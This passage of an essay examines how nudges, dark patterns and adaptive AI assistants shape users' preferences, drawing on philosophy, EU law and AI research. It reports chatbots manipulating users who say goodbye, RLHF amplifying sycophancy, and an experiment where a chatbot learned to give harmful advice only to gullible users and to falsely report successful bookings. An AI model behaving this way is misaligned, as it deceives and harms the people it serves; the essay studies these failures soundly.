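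There is little evidence on how many people think they have self-control problems. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, and 70 percent said they did. In his rejoinder, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), Sugden objected that the question began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such issues, and that it counted even small ones. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. That figure is also hard to interpret, since many customers may bet only occasionally and some who need the button may avoid it.

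Sunstein and Sugden disagree less about paternalism than it first appears. Sunstein answers that he and Thaler openly embrace a mild paternalism, and that their standard is meant to constrain it. He considers even a GPS device paternalistic, because it is supposed to find the way better than the driver can. Sugden replies that by this logic road atlases and car mechanics are also paternalistic, and the word is no longer useful. People use that kind of expertise for a purpose they have chosen.

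Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about what a nudge does to a preference. Sunstein describes Thomas as having acquired a preference. Sugden thinks Thomas's ranking depends on context all along, and the doctor merely supplies one. If Thomas looked at a medical website with the opposite emphasis from the doctor's shortly before the operation, he might wish he had refused. On this view, his approval after the nudge is no more settled than his uncertainty before it.

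Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, suggests that a nudge has changed a preference if the new choice fits with the rest of what the person wants and persists when the nudge is gone. Someone who takes fruit only while it is at the front of the counter has changed their choice but hardly their preference. Over time, though, the same person may develop a taste for fruit and buy it elsewhere, so a nudge that at first only alters choices can end up changing a preference. Bovens is ambivalent about this because the person becomes more consistent, but through a larger change that they did not control.

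### Is there a true preference beneath the errors?

If people's judgments vary with context, a designer might try to work out what they would prefer if they made no errors. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines this approach, which many behavioral economists share. The approach treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct the consistent preference the person would otherwise have acted on.

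One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then decided at what price they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Such a large gap from so small a difference in wording seems irrational, but the experiment does not show which price is mistaken.

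Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent reasoner inside a faulty psychological shell. They test the idea on Joe, who takes cake or fruit in the cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They compare him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, perfect memory, complete information and complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. But he may still be unable to work out, from everything he knows and values, how to weigh pleasure against health. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, just as Joe does. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking, and that ranking could hardly be said to have been hidden in Joe.

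This argument leaves open that people sometimes make mistakes by their own standards. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, because everyone can agree that a lower price is better. Sunstein similarly holds that we can often reasonably assume people have a prior preference that forgetfulness or ignorance keeps them from satisfying, as with Luke. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification more generally by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This standard does not require a perfect reasoner inside anyone. But two different sets of preferences can each fit together, so we could not choose Mary's health plan by coherence alone.

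The philosopher Daniel Hausman once endorsed purification, but in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) he sides with its critics and gives up the "as judged by themselves" standard. He would instead justify nudges with prudential rules of thumb, such as that fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse and that it is good to be healthier. Because such rules are not true of everyone, he thinks they support a nudge, which people can ignore, better than they support a ban. This approach is more candid than attributing the designer's view to the customer, but it assumes that somebody has the authority to act on the rule, and Hausman acknowledges that this assumption is open to dispute.

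### Control and transparency

A nudge that improves someone's life may still be objectionable. In a 2010 essay quoted in Collins (2018), *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Hausman and Welch define autonomy as the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge leaves people's options open but can reduce this control if it works by some means other than rational persuasion. Hausman and Welch compare a law that punishes drivers for not wearing seat belts with hypothetical subliminal messages that make television viewers brush their teeth. They find the messages more alarming. The law is more coercive, but drivers know about it and decide whether to comply.

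They also explain when shaping a choice is easier to accept. If some influence is unavoidable, as in the cafeteria, it must be permissible. A cooling-off period counteracts a rash decision without pushing the person toward any option. It also matters whether the nudge distorts a person's thinking more than the alternative would have. Even so, they hold that someone who plans the influence imposes their will on another person, which is not true of an accidental arrangement of dishes.

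Bovens distinguishes transparency about the type of influence from transparency about each instance, and he requires the second, at least in principle. A government that announced it was using subliminal images would provide only the first, because viewers would still be unable to spot any particular image. Nudges tend to "work better in the dark", so he does not demand a sign beside the fruit explaining its placement. It is enough that a watchful person could notice the arrangement, work out its purpose and complain.

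Others question how much this protects people. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas distinguish noticing a nudge from being able to resist it. A customer who hates fruit will walk past it whether or not they have guessed the manager's plan, but Mary, who has no firm view, is less able to resist. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while responding to a nudge, but that a designer can rely on their reasoning to guide them toward the designer's own ends. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt sets out the political worry that inconspicuous nudges are hard for individuals and voters to control, and so add to a government's unchecked power over citizens.

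### Nudges that adapt to one person

In *Hypernudge*, Yeung (2016) uses the title term for nudges that software personalizes and keeps updating with new data, unlike a cafeteria counter, which looks the same to every customer. She contrasts a speed hump, which slows ambulances along with everyone else, with Google Maps, which calculates a new route whenever a driver ignores its advice. The system adjusts what a person sees in response to that person's behavior and to trends among all its users, and the company keeps the data for other purposes.

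Yeung doubts that consent makes a nudge legitimate. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year, and studies in which people's views about privacy changed with a website's defaults. The preference that is supposed to authorize the nudge may therefore be a product of choice architecture too. She adds that people who agree to the use of their data have not thereby agreed to be deceived.

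Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, objects that the concept of a hypernudge is too loose. He reserves the term for a system of nudges that change over time in response to feedback. Personalization alone, he argues, is not new and needs little technology. For example, one program sent high school students different text messages about financial aid depending on how much of the form they had completed, and he does not count that as a hypernudge. Mills also notes that a uniform nudge may help most people but harm a minority, whom personalization could spare. But hypernudges, he argues, may also burden people with avoiding them, understanding them and being experimented on.

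Adaptation also weakens the safeguard that Bovens relies on. Employees who share a pension default can read it, discuss it and ask their union or a newspaper to object. When a default differs for each user and changes from week to week, people have much less to compare. A watchful user might notice one odd reply, but they couldn't tell which way the assistant was steering them without knowing what it would otherwise have written.

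### Two defaults for Dana

Answer length is the simpler case. Dana asked for short answers, so a short default serves a clear prior preference, as the text messages do for Luke. If she had never mentioned length, she might have grown used to whatever she got, like Mary with her health plan. The length would matter little, and she could see how long each answer was and ask for a different length. But when Dana asked for short answers, she did not know that a few kind sentences would leave little room for her sister's side of the quarrel. Had she known, she might have wanted short answers about most things and longer ones about her family. The assistant could explain this and ask her which she prefers.

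How to classify the assistant's suggestion that Dana talk to her brother depends on when it comes. In the first week, she would rather talk things over with him than type, so the suggestion is a reminder. If she admitted that she keeps meaning to call him but types instead because it is late and typing is easier, the suggestion would help her with self-control, as the pictures helped Ted. By the third month, she prefers the assistant and may find the suggestion irritating. Now imagine a second Dana whose assistant suggested her brother from the start. She still confides in him and is glad that she does, so each Dana approves of the default she had.

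Dana's first-week judgment favors the suggestion, but holding her to it indefinitely could lock her in. Full information might not settle the question either. She could know that her brother asks harder questions and that the assistant is available at midnight, and still have no fixed view of which matters more. Hausman's approach would start from a generalization, perhaps that people usually do better when they keep up close relationships. That rule supports a mild suggestion she can ignore, but it is less secure than the one about fruit and mousse, because some brothers are unkind and a company that gains when Dana types more is not an impartial judge of when to apply it.

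Suppose, finally, that the default adapts, and the assistant stops suggesting that Dana call her brother after she ignores the suggestion twice. For a user whose brother was abusive, this would be clearly better than a fixed rule, but Dana may never notice the change. When the assistant makes the suggestion, she can argue with it or ask why it is there without making it less useful. When the assistant leaves it out, she sees only an ordinary reply. A setting that showed whether the assistant suggests people to talk to, and when that last changed, would let her notice the omission and reverse it.

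## When does a design that adapts to a person become manipulative?

Companies can also use these methods for their own benefit. A pale gray cancel button at the bottom of a page alters choices as predictably as fruit at the front of a counter, but it helps the company keep customers who want to leave. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for designs that steer users into choices that benefit the provider at the users' expense. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, found 1,818 examples, including countdown timers for offers that continued after time ran out. It also identified 22 outside companies that supplied such features ready-made.

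An assistant steers people mostly through the wording of its replies. Researchers now have benchmarks for dark patterns in language models, but it is less obvious when a sentence of sympathy should count as a dark pattern.

### Four grounds for objection

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, reviewed 20 papers, along with laws and regulatory documents, and found no consistent definition of dark patterns. Some papers defined them by what the interface does, such as hiding a price, and others by the designer's intent or the effect on users. Mathur and colleagues argue that critics should say why a design is objectionable, and they distinguish four grounds for objecting. This table gives examples for a website and for Dana's assistant.

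| Ground | On a website | Dana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual welfare | A hidden fee costs the user money | She has company at midnight but sees less of her brother |
| Collective welfare | Customers who can't find the cancel button don't move to a better competitor | A more candid rival may struggle to attract users like her |
| Regulatory objectives | A cookie banner wears people down until they give a consent that the law meant to be free | Depends on whether a law protects the choice in question |
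| Autonomy | A confusing question gets people to agree to something they did not mean to | Her preference changed without her knowing why |

A design can be objectionable on one ground and fine on another. Hausman and Welch's subliminal messages about brushing teeth would improve viewers' health but bypass their judgment. It is hard to tell whether Dana is better or worse off for confiding in her assistant, and the answer would not show whether the change was her own doing. Financial losses are easier to measure, and the best-known experiments on dark patterns started with those losses.

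### Selling people a plan they did not want

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) recruited a large sample of Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population online. According to Strahilevitz's presentation of the same title (2022), the first study took fifteen minutes, and participants spent the first ten answering questions. The researchers then told everyone that their answers showed a heightened concern about privacy and that they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan. The plan would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month, chosen at random. Participants could decline, but the researchers made this harder for some groups.

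| Group | What declining involved | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Clicking "Decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | Passing over a recommended "Accept" button, rejecting the plan on a second screen and giving a reason | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | Further screens about identity theft, with forced waits, and a trick question at the end | 41.9% |

The University of Chicago Law School's article *Dark Patterns* reports that tripling the price did not noticeably reduce acceptance in the groups that faced dark patterns. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody paid anything, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

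The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version more than doubled acceptance without a similar backlash. A company that looked only at complaints would have little reason to remove the mild version. Less educated participants were especially susceptible to it. A second experiment tested individual tricks. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles were the most effective, while messages urging people to act now did not increase acceptance.

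Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the extra 31 percentage points of acceptance in the aggressive group must come from the design. The experiments do not show that the design changed what anyone wanted. A person who misread the trick question would presumably still not want the plan, and would complain when the first bill arrived. That complaint would be evidence that the dark pattern led them to accept something they did not want. If a design instead makes people want the plan, they may not complain.

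### How companion apps respond to goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes a dark pattern that consists entirely of conversation. Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot, and most earn more when people stay longer. Users said goodbye before leaving in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app, and in 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

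The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond to farewells. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The apps answered 37 percent of 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies were worded to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the companion had supposedly taken that day, or described physically holding the user back. Flourish, run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

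The replies came from live products, but no real person was trying to leave, so De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people in controlled chats with 3,300 US adults. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though probably from a low base, since most people write little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, but enjoyment did not. In the last experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would abandon the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. As with the identity-theft plan, the crudest methods harm the company most, and it may more easily get away with replies that only arouse curiosity.

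These replies adapt to the user only minimally. After four exchanges a companion has little information about anyone, so the replies respond to the farewell. The farewell also makes the case easy to judge, because the user has just stated a preference and the app works against it. Dana's assistant may never need to delay a goodbye. If she has come to prefer it to her brother, she will stay because she wants to, and a test of whether the assistant works against her stated wishes will not detect a conflict.

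### Hidden influence

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily find out. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers reasons, and coercion openly removes acceptable options. In 2017, leaked documents showed that Facebook had told an advertiser it could identify moments when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. Such targeting would be covert because teenagers would have no way of knowing why an advertisement appeared when it did.

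Suppose Dana's assistant discloses its personalization on a page she can open, which lists "prefers short, warm answers". The influence on her may still be covert. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) separate settings that a user chooses from changes that the system initiates. In their paper on robots, *Responsible Personalisation*, they argue that control over the change affects both transparency and the potential for manipulation. Dana chose only the tone, and the page doesn't mention the growing agreement that came with the tone. In Bovens's terms, she knows the type of influence but can't recognize instances of it.

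A better disclosure could tell her that requests for warmth tend to make the assistant take her side. The influence would then no longer be hidden, but she might keep drifting away from her sister. The companion experiments give some reason to expect this, since people recognized manipulative farewells and many still wrote more. Defenders of the hidden-influence account could reply that such users see the plea but not the commercial purpose behind it, or that someone who stays to protest hasn't really given in. The second reply seems right for some of the angry participants but is less convincing for those who stayed out of curiosity.

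The requirement that manipulation be intentional is harder to apply. No one at the company meant to keep Dana from calling her sister, and it is doubtful whether the assistant has intentions of the kind this definition requires. If it doesn't, the definition implies that nobody manipulated her, however badly things turned out. *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief by Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), argues that manipulative and addictive designs predictably follow from business models that depend on engagement. A company may not intend a predictable effect, but if it discovers the effect and keeps the design because it is profitable, it has a much weaker excuse than a company that never knew.

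### Indifference to good reasons

Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2022) that manipulation need not be hidden. In his view, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, believe or feel something without caring whether the chosen method reveals good reasons for it. An obvious guilt trip can therefore be manipulative. A companion that tells a user "I exist solely for you" gives no real reason to stay, so it can be manipulative even if the user sees through it. Someone who sincerely tries to offer good reasons and fails is not manipulating, on Klenk's account.

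The account also fits Dana's case more closely. Suppose developers trained her assistant on users' immediate ratings, so that a flattering reply could score as well as one that helped them think clearly. We could test for flattery by giving the assistant Dana's story with the roles reversed, so that the storyteller started the fight. If it still took the storyteller's side, its agreement would depend little on who was right. We could run this test without knowing the developers' intentions, and telling Dana about the personalization would not change the result.

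Klenk's account still requires some intention, because the manipulator must be aiming at something. Not caring about reasons isn't enough to make the assistant a manipulator, since a thermostat doesn't care about them either. The company is a more plausible candidate, because it aims to keep its users and may or may not check whether its product gives them good reasons. But if the company honestly tried to check and missed the problem, it would not count as careless, and Dana would still be in the same position. Whether someone manipulated her is therefore a separate question from whether her preference changed in a way she could accept.

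The test may also be too broad. A warm tone gives Dana no reason to believe anything, but she asked for it, and few people would call a café manipulative for playing pleasant music. One could reply that manipulation comes in degrees and is often trivial, but it would be more useful to ask when people rely on the assistant for reasons. Dana does when she asks whether she was right to hang up on her sister, but not when she asks for short answers. If the assistant answers the question about her sister with whatever will please her, it doesn't give her the reasoned judgment she asked for.

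### What European law requires

Philosophers still disagree about what counts as manipulation, but the European Union already has two general bans on manipulative technology, and some developers have written their own rules. One of these bans, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), forbids online platforms to design, organize or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article does not require proof of harm, and it does not seem to require intent either, because the accompanying recital describes dark patterns as distorting choices "either on purpose or in effect".

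That wording would suit adaptive assistants, but the article probably doesn't cover most conversations with them. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, whereas Dana's chats are private. The article also exempts practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers. It allows the European Commission to issue guidelines on particular designs, such as repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice they've already made.

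The AI Act applies directly to assistants, but the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that it places minimal obligations on chatbots beyond the prohibitions in Article 5. Two of those prohibitions, in force since February 2025, concern manipulation.

| What a regulator must show | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
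| Distortion | The aim or effect of materially distorting behavior by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect of materially distorting behavior |
| Decision | One that the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm to someone, either actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to someone, either actual or reasonably likely |

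The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 read "purposefully" fairly broadly, although the word seems to require intention. They apply it to techniques that objectively aim to undermine free choice, even if a system learned them from its training data or from human feedback without the developer wanting it to. A recital to the Act also states that harm may accumulate over time and that the provider need not have intended it. The Act therefore does not exclude influence just because it is slow.

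Even so, it would be hard to apply Article 5(1)(a) to Dana. A regulator would first need to identify a decision, but she never decided to give up on her sister. She waited, evening after evening, and the regulator would have to show that she would have called without the assistant. The regulator would also have to show that the assistant impaired her ability to make an informed decision. That is plausible if its replies left her with a false picture of the quarrel. But she could shift from her brother to the assistant while knowing all the relevant facts about both, and by the third month she is choosing what she prefers. Finally, a cooler relationship with a sibling is a real loss, but it may not be significant harm in law.

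Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a separate decision, but it covers only certain vulnerabilities. Being upset after a quarrel isn't a vulnerability due to age or disability, and lawyers could argue over whether loneliness is a "specific social situation". The clause fits better when a system exploits, for example, the debts of someone in poverty. Both prohibitions seem to be written for cases where somebody pushes a person with a settled will toward a harmful act. They are difficult to apply to an assistant that gradually changes the will itself.

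### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it before it becomes law. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 10 borrows much of its wording from the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface. It would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. A separate list names ten designs that would always be illegal, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse.

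In the proposal, distorting "economic behavior" covers more than influencing purchases. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. Dana's choice to keep confiding in the assistant could then fall under the act even if she never paid for anything. Her choice not to call her sister would not, since it involves no trader. The proposal might therefore protect her against an assistant that keeps her typing without addressing her loss of contact with her sister, which matters more to her family.

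The proposal also revises the idea of a vulnerable consumer. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not just from belonging to a group such as the elderly. However, the circumstances must be grave enough to impair the person's judgment. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can observe these states and adapt to them. Dana on the night of the quarrel with her sister would be a good example, though a court might well decide that the quarrel was not grave enough.

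Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this proposal and the parallel KIDS Act. A leaked draft included systems that use simulated relationships to prolong a conversation, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes the test as whether a company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. Including foreseeable effects avoids most of the dispute over intention, because a company that trains a companion to maximize time in the app would struggle to argue that compulsive use was unforeseeable.

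For adults, though, the main remedy is an off switch. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that users will face more tiresome settings, as they did with cookie banners, and notes that 58 percent of the consultation's respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. She also warns that companies may use the switch to defend designs that Article 10 should forbid outright. Meineck (2026) complains in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that most personalized advertising would remain legal for adults. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favored a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but it left the ban out of the proposal.

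An off switch would help a user whose companion begs them not to go, because they can see what they want to stop. But Dana would first have to suspect that something was wrong with replies she likes. It is also unclear what the switch would turn off for her. She asked for the warmth and might reasonably want to keep it, while the agreement that came with it is not a separate feature the company could list in a menu.

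## How can an assistant entrench or shift preferences without anyone intending it?

Ordinary features of an assistant can together entrench or shift a preference that nobody set out to change. Dana asked for a tone, developers trained the model to write replies that people like, and the assistant's memory carried her remarks about her sister from one chat to the next. As a result, the assistant agreed with her, though nobody had designed it to. Researchers studying recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in a feed, worked out part of how this happens before chatbots were common.

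### Systems that gain by changing their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that developers score on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. For example, it might drive away people with unusual tastes, or alter the interests of those who stay.

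Whether a system learns to do this depends on its training. If training rewards only the next click, the system gains nothing from making tomorrow's users more predictable, and the incentive stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This outer loop compares results over longer periods, so it favors copies whose users have become easier to predict. In a simulated news feed, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further with the outer loop, even though the measure of success was the same.

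*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that offers someone 30 political articles and earns a reward for each click. One user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for centrist or right-wing ones. The simulation assumes that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to as much as 75 percent. The recommender first tested which way the user leaned. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and later returned to left-wing ones, which now got more clicks. It learned a similar strategy for every user except the centrist.

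The reward counted clicks and did not include polarization. But the researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the result shows what such a system would learn if people react as the simulation assumes, not that they do react that way.

### Why approval rewards agreement

Chatbots can affect preferences more directly. Developers usually train them partly on people's comparisons of replies. A reward model learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that this model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this training can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or affirming the user more than is warranted.

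Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when training has this effect. Before this stage, the model gives reply y to prompt x with probability π₀(y | x). Training favors replies with a high score r(x, y) but penalizes moving far from the original model. The ideal result is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where β is how hard training pushes toward high scores, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

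Suppose every reply either agrees with Dana or challenges her, and agreeing replies score one point more. In the standard model of such comparisons, a one-point gap means raters prefer the agreeing reply 73 percent of the time. The table shows the share of replies that would agree with her after training, for two starting points.

| Training pressure β | Model that first agreed 50% of the time | Model that first agreed 1% of the time |
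|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |

When β is above 1, the first model agrees more often than the raters favored agreement. The second model changes much less, which is desirable because it already treats the claim as false. Dana's quarrel is closer to the first case, because a model that has heard only her side has little basis for being certain who was at fault.

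Agreement can increase even if agreeing replies score worse on average, because the exponential factor gives a few very high scores heavy weight. Suppose challenging replies always score 1, while 90 percent of agreeing replies score 0 and 10 percent score 4, for an average of 0.4. If half of the model's replies agree before training, light training (β = 0.1) reduces that share to 49 percent, but stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 70 percent. A company could therefore test a lightly trained model, find no increase in agreement, and then make it sycophantic by training it further with the same reward.

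Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. Any sycophancy in the original model would remain. Their definition of sycophancy also covers only agreement with false claims, and in most family quarrels developers can't verify which claims are false.

### Learning which users to please

In an earlier experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the approval comes from the users themselves. Language models played the users and gave a chatbot thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the trained version, and repeated the process. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that developers had already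 trained to behave safely.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To report a success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after the user took a harmful step | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the step |
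| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To endorse even extreme views |

The therapy chatbot entrenched what users already wanted, while the advice chatbot shifted users who were undecided about, for example, whether to try smoking. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because its simulated users enjoyed the harmful step and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

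At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a minority do so, and gave these users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behavior only with them. When two almost identical users had the same problem, it gave sound advice to the independent one and harmful advice to the gullible one. A reviewer who sampled conversations at random would mostly see good advice.

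The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed in examples from standard safety training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to replace its false reports of success with doubts about whether the trip was a good idea, which are harder to recognize as a problem.

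These were simulated users and small models, and nobody has shown that real users reward chatbots in quite this way. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough. They also point out that a chatbot generally has no information about the paid raters companies usually employ, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average, whereas it may have a great deal of information about a user, especially if it has a memory.

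### Approval from real users

Five months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company released it on April 24 and 25, 2025, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day.

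The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The new version did well in the usual evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release.

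Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. An experiment at Meta better isolates the effect of approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. They then randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

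The version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. Its replies were more cheerful but not longer. It ended about half as many replies with a question and said "bye" four times as often, sometimes when the user didn't want to leave. People often give a heart to a friendly farewell, so training had made farewells more common. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support (which includes Dana's conversations) and casual companionship. Users put hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so a small number of reactions changed how the chatbot spoke to everyone.

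Meta's later paper *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) concludes that predictions of user reactions are unsuitable as a direct training reward. People tend to give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying questions that led to it, so the reward favors long answers over questions. If the assistant asked Dana what she had said before she hung up on her sister, she would probably not give the question a thumbs-up, even if it was the most useful part of the conversation. Meta's team still used the predictions to help rank candidate replies.

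### Why shorter horizons remove only some incentives

In its first public statement about GPT-4o, which the developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This seems to be a reason for training with a longer horizon, which counts effects further into the future, but the recommender experiments seem to be a reason for a shorter one. Carroll and colleagues explain how both conclusions can be right.

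A system can't learn a strategy whose benefits come after its horizon ends, so a short horizon can keep it from learning to influence users, as in the conspiracy example. The political recommender got fewer clicks while it showed left-wing users right-wing articles, so a system that counted only the next click would have had no incentive to do this. But a short horizon also doesn't account for the later drawbacks of influence, as with clickbait.

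A system can learn to agree with users without any long-term strategy, because agreement can earn approval immediately. Dana may give a thumbs-up within seconds to a reply that takes her side. Her preference for waiting becomes firmer as a side effect, and the system doesn't have to gain anything from that. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, each conversation consisted of a single reply, and training still made the chatbot harmful. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attributed this to unstable training.

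A longer horizon would discourage agreement if the resulting harm eventually lowered the score, for example if Dana had a miserable family holiday and blamed the assistant. But if she has become content to avoid her sister, her ratings may stay high, and a longer horizon would credit more of those ratings to the replies that changed her.

Companies may also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week or two later, and they suggest using predicted hearts to help decide which models to release. OpenAI looks at usage patterns, among other things, when it tests a new model on a small group. Selecting models this way resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because the company keeps whichever model brings people back, even though each model may learn only from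 reactions to single replies.

Even a perfectly short horizon would not guarantee that preferences stay the same. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. An assistant can influence its users through what it remembers about them, even after its training has ended.

### How memory feeds back into the conversation

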